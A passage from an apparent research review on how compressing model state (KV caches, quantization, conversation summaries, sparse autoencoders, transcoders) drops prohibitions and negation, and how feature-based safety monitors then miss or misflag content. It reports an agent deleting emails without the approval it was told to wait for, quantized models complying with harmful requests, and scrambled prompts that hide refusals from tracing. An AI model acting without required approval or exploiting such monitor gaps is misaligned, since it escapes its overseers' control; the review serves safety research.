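| SnapKV | +0.05 / +0.05 | +0.05 / +0.12 |
| H2O | +0.01 / +0.02 | +0.02 / +0.11 |

Uneven shares therefore explain much of the damage under StreamingLLM but little of it under H2O. Neither remedy isolates the effect of preserving the prohibition's meaning. The protected phrase includes the exact reply the model should give, so the benefit may come from preserving that reply rather than the word "not".

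A better control would put a positive instruction of the same length in the same place, such as one to end every reply with the company's name. If it failed at the same rate, the negative wording would be irrelevant. Without that control, the evidence better supports position and the discard rule as causes than negative wording. Compression also doesn't explain all the leakage, since the models leaked heavily with the full cache in a separate test with prompts of 3,000–4,000 words.

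### Refusals that the weights hold

A model can also refuse because of its training, without any prohibition in the prompt. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of filler, and evicted 70% of the cache. The model still refused, but in different words. A filter that looks for stock refusal phrases detected refusals in 98% of responses before eviction and 80.5% after, while a trained classifier detected them in 99% and 99.5%. When the two disagreed, a human annotator agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases.

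Removing the safety instructions from the prompt made little difference. The classifier still counted 97.5% refusals after eviction, so those refusals can't have depended on a cached prohibition. But on another set of harmful requests, the classifier's count fell from 97% to 92.5% after eviction, and *AnchorKV* (2026) also reports weaker safety behaviour at high compression.

Quantization is a closer parallel to an SAE, because every token stays in the cache with a slightly wrong vector. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested it on eleven models. With 4 bits per number, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused before quantization, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B was safe at 3 bits but complied with 91.8% at 2 bits.

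Their explanation resembles the weak-signal account. Suppose one dimension of the keys runs from −28 to 28, and a 4-bit format uses the same 15 evenly spaced values for every dimension. The values are then 4 apart, so a dimension that only runs from −1 to 1 is rounded to 0 on every token. If the refusal depends on that small dimension, the refusal is lost even though the large dimensions barely change. Giving each dimension its own scale puts the values in the small one about 0.14 apart, close enough to preserve it. This repair worked well in models where refusal depended on small dimensions, but not in models where it depended on the largest ones.

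Refusals don't always fail first. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1 predicted text badly but reversed only 1.7% of its refusals. At 2 bits, Yi-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before. Its refusals of safe requests also rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, so it seems to have lost the distinction between safe and unsafe requests rather than just become more compliant.

### Rules missing from summaries

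AI agents that work for hours often replace their earlier conversation with a written summary, a process called compaction. Compaction shortens text rather than activations, but it gives direct evidence about the loss of permission requirements. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. Her large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent went ahead without approval. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Yue's explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

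*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this experimentally. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait for approval. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in context.

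In a wider test, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. They dropped constraints on how the model should reach its answer more often than constraints on its actions. Position also mattered, as summaries by language models usually kept a constraint more often when it came late in the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests that rules are also lost because they may exist only in the conversation, whereas an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files.

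Wang and colleagues got retention above 90% by having a small model copy constraints into a separate list and attaching that list to the summary. A separate copy of a rule survives as long as the compression step can't delete it.

### Negation Neglect

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new text, which changes its weights. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to implant false facts with thousands of invented articles and textbooks. The models often applied a false fact in related tasks and defended it when challenged. Making the invented sources look more or less credible had little effect, and the models still adopted the false facts when the documents began with disclaimers.

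Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues tested much stronger disclaimers in May 2026 and named the result Negation Neglect. They made up six claims, one of which was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the start and end saying that it was false. For the main experiment they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked it 50 questions. These are the belief rates, with two follow-up tests in the last rows:

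| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| The documents with warnings in its prompt, no training | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with the negation in the claim's own sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

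Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The 15.3% shows that the model could understand the warnings when it read them, so the problem was in what it learned from them.

Negation within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", mostly worked. The 7% came from a claim that an invented person was a dentist. The model denied it in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. However, this comparison changed more than the position of the "not", because the team wrote new documents that treated the claim as a myth throughout.

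Other labels failed too. In the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, average belief rose from 12% to over 97% with every alternative the team tried, including labels that called the claim fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true. The failure of the 3% label is a loss of epistemic modality, since the model learned an unlikely possibility as a fact. The team also trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning not to behave that way. Qwen3-30B-A3B picked up the behaviour about as often with the warnings as without them, though this was not true of every model.

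To find out why, the team trained a model on the documents with repeated warnings, along with answers to 150 questions about the claim. None of the answers endorsed it. The model learned to deny the claim, and its prediction loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the answers. When the team removed the answers and continued training, belief quickly returned. A model that rejects the claim can therefore predict the documents equally well, but ordinary training moves the model towards belief. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit the data, but they don't explain where it comes from.

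A model's weights can store a claim's status as fiction, which ordinary fine-tuning often loses. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found that models trained on documents with fiction labels called the claims fictional only about 9% of the time. A module that edits the training updates raised this to about 91%, even though the documents no longer had labels.

These results don't measure compression of an activation. Fine-tuning has no original vector to compare with a reconstruction, so it has no retention ratio, and the 88.6% can't be used to estimate how often an SAE would drop a "not". But the training objectives are similar. Training a model to predict the documents does little to make it reject the claim, and training an SAE to minimize squared error does little to make it keep a faint negation.

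### When a qualifier sits apart from its claim

The defence and the directive are in different cache entries, and the warning and the claim in the flagged documents are in different sentences, so one can be lost while the other remains intact. A sparse code has the same weakness if "share" and "negation" are separate features, because dropping the negation leaves what looks like an ordinary description of sharing. Losing a feature this way is a more basic failure than the one in the rules about who may enter, where every feature survived but the link between them was lost.

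An experimenter could test whether distance matters by passing three versions of a ban through one SAE:

- Do not share the file.
- Ignore the next instruction. Share the file.
- Share the file. Ignore that instruction.

In the first two, the activation at "share" can contain information about the ban, so we can use the retention ratio to test whether the SAE preserves that information better when the "not" is close. In the third, the activation can't contain it, because these models process text from left to right and the cancellation comes after "share". Even a perfect reconstruction of that activation would therefore look like permission.

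## What a replacement model could leave out

A feature list describes what an activation contains. To find out how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers build a replacement model, a copy that swaps some of the original components for sparse, readable ones. They then trace the answer back through those readable components. If the copy lacks a prohibition, the trace may show the wrong reason for any answer that depends on that prohibition.

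### Transcoders and error terms

A transcoder imitates a layer's MLP, also called its feed-forward layer. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input and predicts its output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the standard form for an MLP input **h**:

**z** = f(**W₁h** + **b₁**)  and  **ŷ** = **W₂z** + **b₂**

Here **z** lists the feature strengths, most of which the function f and the training keep at zero, and **ŷ** is the prediction of the MLP's true output **y**. Training minimises the squared difference between **ŷ** and **y**, which pushes a transcoder towards skipping rare or faint features, as it does an SAE.

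In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They built two kinds of replacement model from these transcoders.

The full replacement model swaps every MLP output for its reconstruction and runs on its own. Attention works as usual, but it acts on slightly wrong activations, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

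The local replacement model applies to a single prompt. At every token and layer it adds an error term, **e** = **y** − **ŷ**, which is exactly what the transcoders missed. It also freezes the attention weights and some normalization terms at the values the original model computed on that prompt. Its output therefore always matches the original model's, so the match is no evidence that the transcoders are good. Even if the transcoders predicted only zeros, the outputs would match, because the error terms would equal **y**.

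Suppose a model leans towards "yes" by 2 units unless its MLPs signal that something is forbidden. On one prompt, that signal adds 4 units towards "no", so the model answers "no". If the transcoders reproduce only 1 of those 4 units, the full replacement model still leans towards "yes" by 1 unit and gives the wrong answer. The local replacement model answers "no", but 3 of the 4 units come from error terms that nobody can interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour fully on its own, and by that standard only the full version is a real test.

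Researchers trace the local version. Once attention is fixed, the remaining connections between features are linear, so researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to each later one. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another ran from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features.

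A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the team removes the nodes that least influence the answer. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. This step could remove a weak prohibition even if the transcoders had captured it.

### What the fidelity scores count

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with open-source software. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used ordinary single-layer transcoders to study how AI agents store and retrieve facts. Their results and Anthropic's use four different measures:

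| Measure | What it counts | Reported values |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the variation in MLP outputs the transcoders reproduce | 0.7–0.8 (Draye and colleagues) |
| Next-token agreement | How often the replacement model's top next token matches the original's | 50% (Ameisen and colleagues), 98.7% (Mao and colleagues) |
| Replacement score | The share of influence on the answer that runs from the prompt through features, without starting at an error term | About 0.8 (Draye and colleagues), 0.61 in a sample graph (Ameisen and colleagues) |
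| Completeness | The share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged with more weight on influential nodes | 0.95 (Draye and colleagues), 0.80 in the same sample graph (Ameisen and colleagues) |

The two agreement figures aren't comparable. Anthropic used varied text and excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Mao and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 150 prompts built from fixed templates, so their 98.7% means 148 matches. In describing the test, they also don't say whether the replacement model included error terms. If it did, near-perfect agreement would be automatic.

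Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of four nodes, and each gets 5% of its input from error terms. Completeness is 0.95, but the share of influence that traces back to the prompt is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and it is lower for longer chains. For the sample graph in the table, single-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness as cross-layer ones (0.78 against 0.80) but a much lower replacement score (0.37 against 0.61). On another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Since 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is about 0.40 and 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.60, path length could account for most of the gap.

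Both scores usually measure the size of an influence but not its direction, which is a problem for negation. Suppose some features push towards "yes" by 5 units, others push against it by 5, and an error term pushes against it by 1. The features supply 10 of the 11 units, or 91% of the influence, but they cancel each other out, so the error term determines the answer.

A graph with a low replacement score can still be useful. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automatically grouped the features in a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their groups had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a hand-labelled version. When they tried to use the groups to change the model's answer for 49 other states to Austin, the automatic groups worked for 40 states and the hand-labelled ones for 38.

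Explained variance doesn't determine behaviour either. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, researchers came to prefer transcoders to SAEs trained on MLP outputs partly because transcoders changed the model's predictions less at a similar level of unexplained variance. However, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites tests on six layers of Gemma 2 2B in which transcoders did strictly worse. Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable, so they train on reconstruction error as a stand-in. Their software can also compress the stored training activations to save disk space, which introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error. A transcoder could therefore learn from activations that had already lost a faint signal.

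### What an average can hide

Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 980 of 1,000 prompts, and the response to 20 of the 1,000 depends on a prohibition. The models could disagree on exactly those 20 prompts. Agreement would then be 98% overall but 0% on the prompts that depend on a prohibition.

A small random sample of prompts might miss the problem. If one prompt in 1,000 depends on a prohibition, a sample of 150 has an 86% chance of containing none. Testing prohibitions requires prompts written for the purpose. To be 95% confident that the replacement agrees with the original model on at least 98% of such prompts, a tester would need to try 149 of them and find no disagreements.

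Averages over layers have the same weakness. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B that left 27% of the variance unexplained on average. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was less than 4% in the last layer and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 (of 36). Their method gives more features to the difficult layers, but it improved layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and made the last nine layers worse. Llama-3.1-8B does much of its processing of negation in its middle layers. If Qwen3-8B is similar, its transcoders may be least accurate near the layers that matter most for negation, although nobody has checked whether the unexplained variance includes information about negation.

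### Tracing "You may not share the file"

Take the prompt "You may not share the file, so the answer is", and suppose the model continues with "no". If the model works like those in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attention carries "not" to "share" and later carries the negated concept to the end of the prompt. An attribution graph for the prompt might contain this path:

"not" → a prohibition feature at "share" → a feature that promotes "no" → "no"

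Frozen attention still carries information, so the graph can show that the "not" influenced the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "not" when it processed "share". That matters for a prompt such as "You may not open the folder, but you may share the file, so the answer is", where the "not" shouldn't apply to "share". One model might follow the grammar, while another might attach each "not" to the nearest verb. Both could produce the same graphs for these two prompts and then disagree on a sentence where the nearest verb is the wrong one.

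In some cases the main effect of "not" is to change where the model attends. When Gemma 3-12B handled a negated question correctly, the head that Yoon and colleagues studied gave words like "Spain" only about a quarter of the attention it usually gave them. In a graph with frozen attention, the arrow from "Spain" through this head would be correspondingly weaker, other things being equal, but nothing in the graph would connect that weakness to the "not".

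Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". One is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B beside the right option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A permission question with lettered options would probably have the same problem. No fidelity score would detect the omission, because the local replacement model takes its attention weights from the original. Even a graph with a perfect replacement score could omit the step that decided the answer.

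Mao and colleagues offer a possible example. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, switching off the ten features that looked most important for storing facts had almost no effect on the model's output, and neither did switching off the ten for retrieving them. Yet the complete memory system answered 34% of the test questions correctly. Storage and retrieval may depend on many weak features, or attention may carry out much of both. They therefore limit their claim of "no detectable signal" to what passes through the MLPs.

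A prohibition can also end up in an error term. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so the trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues found this when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They point out that transcoders are likely to do badly on text so unlike normal prompts. But people who want to get around a prohibition have a reason to write prompts like that.

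The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Permission could work similarly, with "you may" suppressing a feature that would otherwise cause a refusal. The graph for an allowed request would then omit the suppressed feature. To find such features, the team compared a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and looked at every feature active in at least one of them. "You may share" and "You may not share" would be a suitable pair for studying permission.

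### When feature effects don't add up

Someone reading a graph may assume that the effects of separate features can be added. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026) tests this assumption for SAEs. The experimenters removed random subsets of the 16 strongest features on each prompt and compared the change in the model's behaviour with a prediction that added up individual effects. The sign error is the share of new subsets for which the predicted direction of the change is wrong.

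In the six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, unexplained variance had almost no correlation with sign error, so a good reconstruction score gave little indication of whether combined effects would have the expected direction. The share of behavioural variation that adding up the effects failed to explain was a better predictor. Its correlation with sign error was 0.27 for copying, 0.43 for subject-verb agreement and 0.40 for working out who receives something in a sentence.

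The experiment kept the reconstruction error throughout, so a bad reconstruction did no direct damage. This may partly explain the weak correlation. Local replacement models also keep their error terms, so the warning plausibly applies to them, but the experiment didn't test transcoders or negation.

Adding up the effects of individual features often predicts well how subsets of features will rank. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.98, and taking pairs of features into account raised it to nearly 1. The predictions were much less accurate for features that the experimenters added to steer Llama-3.1-8B on a set of exam questions, where the correlation was 0.59, or 0.78 with pairs.

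Negation is a likely exception because its effect depends on what it negates. Here is an invented example:

| Features left in place | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|
| Permission and negation | −3 |
| Permission only | +3 |
| Negation only | −4 |
| Neither | −3.5 |

Starting from the first row, removing negation changes the lean by +6 and removing permission changes it by −1. Adding these gives a predicted change of +5 for removing both, but the actual change is −0.5. The prediction has the wrong sign because removing the negation raises the lean much only if there is a permission for the negation to cancel.

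Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features and comparing the results with the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the difference grew in later layers. Larger dictionaries increased this difference somewhat, so they may improve the reconstruction without making the graph better at predicting what would happen if a prohibition were absent.

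### Recovering the missing parts

Defenders of the method can reply that attention can also be broken down into features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly one token attends to another, which is **x**ᵀ**Wx**′ for their activations **x** and **x**′ and a fixed matrix **W**. Writing each activation as a sum of SAE features plus an error gives

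score = Σ fᵢ f′ⱼ (**dᵢ**ᵀ**Wdⱼ**) + terms that involve biases and errors

Each term in the sum shows how much a pair of features, one from each token, raises or lowers the score. For the sharing prompt, a large term might pair a verb feature at "share" with a negation feature at "not", which would give the missing reason.

Kamath and colleagues studied opposites, though they didn't test negation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand". The attention heads that connected "small" to "large" depended partly on features for the idea of an opposite. When the team suppressed these features, the model produced synonyms of "small" instead. In another test, the model correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. When the team replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input used to compute certain heads' attention scores, the answer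 changed to "No". Both cases suggest that the method can find a step in attention that reverses an answer.

The method provides the attention scores for every token, but someone still has to look through them by hand to find the competitor that mattered. Competitors matter because the attention a token gets depends on their scores as well as its own. Suppose "share" can attend only to "You", "may" and "not", with scores of 1, 1 and 3. Then "not" gets e³ ÷ (e + e + e³), or 79%, of the attention. If the score for "may" rises to 4, "not" gets only 26%, although its own score hasn't changed. Error terms can also hide part of the computation. In the multiple-choice example, the team found features for "correct answer" that steered attention to the right option, but couldn't fully see how the model had computed them.

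*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) breaks down attention scores into features, including some that bind related items together, and measures how much of each score those features leave unexplained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for inspecting individual attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In ten graphs, explaining 90% of the influence through attention took 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. However, these simpler graphs describe the retrained model, which may not handle a prohibition the way the original does.

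Error terms in a graph show that something unnamed influenced the answer, and how strongly, whereas a plain feature list gives no sign that a prohibition was lost. An error term is also a vector, so one can apply a probe to it. One could take the MLP outputs at "share" for many pairs like "may share" and "may not share", and calculate the retention ratio with **ŷ** and **y** in place of **x̂** and **x**. In the example where the transcoders kept 1 of 4 units, the ratio would be 0.25 if the allowed version of the prompt had no such signal. None of these papers reports this measurement for negation or permission.

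A graph can also explain a probe's score instead of the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces this score back through the features that produced it. Using this method on a probe for prohibition could show which features make the ban detectable, even on prompts where the model answers "yes".

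## What a feature-based monitor could miss

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model works and raises an alarm when it detects something harmful or forbidden. A dense probe calculates its score from the full activation. A feature-based monitor uses only SAE features, so people can see which features caused an alarm, but it cannot use anything in the reconstruction error.

### "Do mix", "never mix" and "is it legal?"

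Suppose a monitor reads conversations about cleaning products and should raise an alarm only when someone recommends a dangerous mixture. It adds 3 points for the topic of mixing chemicals and 2 for an instruction, subtracts 5 for a negation and 4 for a question, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 2.5.

| Message | Score from the full activation | Score if only the topic feature survives |
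|---|---|---|
| Do mix these chemicals. | 3 + 2 = 5, alarm | 3, alarm |
| Never mix these chemicals. | 3 + 2 − 5 = 0 | 3, alarm |
| Is mixing these legal? | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3, alarm |

When the compressed representation keeps only the topic, the monitor raises two false alarms, one of them on good safety advice. Raising the threshold above 3 removes both but also misses the dangerous advice. No threshold can separate the dangerous advice from the other two messages, because all three have the same score.

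The opposite error is to miss harmful text about a harmless topic. "Never open a window while you use this cleaner" is bad advice, but a monitor that detects only the topic of ventilation has no basis for flagging it.

Partial loss can cause a mistake. If the topic and the instruction survive intact but the negation has a retention ratio of 0.25, "Never mix these chemicals" scores 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 and still triggers an alarm. With these weights, more than half of the negation signal has to survive to prevent this. Retraining the monitor on the compressed activations could give negation a larger weight, but this would also amplify any noise along the same direction.

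### Harmful intent in prompts to Gemma

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of the two kinds of monitor. The task was to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. To test the monitors under distribution shift, the researchers used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with different attempts to get the model to comply.

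The team also wrote harmless prompts that contained harmful text. Some asked how many words the text had. Others put the text in a numbered list of instructions and told the model to ignore that item. A monitor that recognises only the topic would probably mistake these prompts for harmful ones.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on new prompts like those in training and about 0.999 on the shifted test. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the shifted test. The team had expected these probes to do better than the dense probe on the shifted test, because a short list of meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

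SAE features did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two collections. A monitor trained on that data could correctly classify "Is mixing these legal?" as harmless just because it is a question. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too.

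### Probing the reconstruction

A probe on 20 features can fail because the SAE lost the information or because the other features contain it. To separate these causes, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the whole reconstruction **x̂**. Because **x̂** has as many dimensions as the original activation and the type of probe is the same, the probes' inputs differ only by the reconstruction error. This is the closest available test of how much information a monitor loses by using an SAE.

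On new prompts like those in training, the feature-based probe's AUC was only 0.002 lower than the full-activation probe's, but on the shifted test it was 0.048 lower. On that test, the feature-based probe scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 comparisons, compared with about once in 1,000 for the full-activation probe. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data narrowed the gap by only about a fifth, to 0.039.

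A loss of 0.048 is what would result if the probe ranked about a tenth of the harmless prompts at random and made no other new mistakes:

0.5 × 0.096 = 0.048

It could also come from slightly worse rankings throughout, and the average doesn't show which.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction lacks relevant information. But the information may have survived, and the probe may have learned a direction that worked only on the training collections. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the shifted prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

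### More tasks and larger dictionaries

A much broader comparison suggests that the DeepMind result is not peculiar to harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then scored it on test data. When they repeated the process with SAE probes among the options, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

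SAE probes also gave no average improvement when there were few training examples, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 entries to about a million made little difference to these probes, but SAEs with more active features per token did better. This fits the weak-signal account better than the rarity account, because a weak signal can be lost when too few features are active per token, whereas a rare one can be lost when the dictionary has too few entries. But most of the tasks concern fairly common properties, such as sentiment or topic, which even a small dictionary would probably include.

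A monitor's designers also have to choose which tokens it reads. Most of these probes read only the last one. The study's lead authors, Subhash and Josh, report in a post that SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of tasks, and on 19.6% when the probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. That figure fell to 8.7% against a baseline that also read every token. Using the highest strength helps a monitor detect a "never" early in a long prompt, but it obscures what the "never" applies to, as with the rules about who may enter.

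Some features that seem to detect harm identify which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and tested each detector on a dataset it hadn't seen in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the AUC of a dense probe from 0.996 to 0.912. A probe on SAE features reached 0.838. Across the models with SAEs, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts whose usefulness depended on the dataset.

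The largest reported gaps come from SAEGuardBench, which covers prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. On the benchmark's project page, Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, gives these AUCs:

| Model | Full activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

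Rahman's explanation, a version of the weak-signal account, is that some directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts have little variance. In an analysis of those directions, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the error. The page doesn't identify what that component represents, so it could be negation, prompt style or something else.

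The score of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is no better than guessing. Fomin's SAE features for the instruction-trained version of that model did far better, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the prompts, the layer and the SAE, though its direction is the same in both studies.

### Where SAE features did better

Several teams report the opposite result. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features beat full activations on safety-related classification, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.8. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses selected SAE features to check text as a model generates it. In its examples, the features were active on the relevant tokens, while detectors trained on token-by-token labels raised alarms too easily.

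*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, September 2026) studies monitors that model only safe text and treat anything unusual as suspicious. One existing method, CVDD, groups the safe examples into clusters and measures how far a new example lies from the nearest centre. Using SAE features instead of full activations raised CVDD's average AUC across five models from 0.692 to 0.806.

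That gain is specific to CVDD. Two standard statistical methods reached 0.893 and 0.903 with full activations, and the two new SAE methods reached 0.904 and 0.909. A supervised dense probe, whose training data included harmful examples, scored between 0.972 and 0.993 on those five models.

Of the two new methods, the one that reached 0.904 keeps only the features that are active most often on safe text, so it would discard a feature for a rare authorisation even if the SAE had one. The other, which had the best result at 0.909, uses the size of the reconstruction error as its score, a measure of what the features leave out.

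The method that keeps frequent features did poorly on unfamiliar harmless text. When Chen, Kur and colleagues added two new kinds, the method's AUC was between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. On some models, it usually scored the new harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. Calibrating on 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUC to at least 0.962. The other new SAE-based method then did slightly better than the supervised probe on all six models tested.

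SAE probes have also worked in a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is a vendor's account of a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' data. On real messages, SAE probes missed fewer of these details than probes on full activations did. They also did better on Japanese text, but not in a test on English text alone. A smaller fine-tuned language model matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and beat them when covering half was enough.

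Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones: a larger shift between training and real data, a smaller dictionary, the use of Japanese, and a task that labels individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The last reason limits what the result implies about consent. A phone number is personal information whether or not its owner agreed to share it, so the system can label every token correctly without representing consent.

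### What the labels leave out

None of these comparisons isolates negation, permission, modality or legality. Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic, tone and source, so a detector can do well without using words such as "not" or "may". The legal-factor study came closer to isolating legality, but its features may also have relied on typical wording.

The DeepMind prompts that tell a model to ignore an instruction come closest to testing negation, because the harmful text stays the same while the surrounding words cancel it. However, Smith and colleagues used such prompts only in the training data. Their shifted test asked the model to repeat harmful text in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words, so the loss of 0.048 does not measure how much information about negation was lost.

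Category names can be misleading. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), 131 of 134 meaningful SAE features responded strongly to prompts in the category "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". That category is a topic, so it could include both a question about whether an activity is legal and a warning that it isn't. The SAE also took its input from the model's first layer, which is unlikely to contain a legal status that the model has to work out from the facts.

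A feature-based monitor could also miss whether a request is permitted, because the same request can be allowed for one user and forbidden for another. A benchmark that gives each prompt a fixed label can't test for this. It would need to include the same request under two sets of rules.

### When violations are rare

A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that are real. If a share *p* of messages are violations, and the monitor catches a share *r* of them and raises a false alarm on a share *a* of the others, then

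precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Chen, Kur and colleagues report *r* with *a* set at 5%. For Llama 3 8B, the supervised dense probe caught 90.5% of harmful cases and the method that keeps frequent SAE features caught 45.7%. The comparison favours the dense probe, which had seen harmful examples. Putting these rates into the formula gives:

| Share of violations | Precision of the dense probe | Precision of the SAE method |
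|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% |

If 1 in 1,000 messages is a violation, either monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 messages, which would contain only 100 violations. Catching twice as many violations would only double the precision. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the SAE method's precision from 0.9% to about 31%, even if it still caught only 45.7% of violations.

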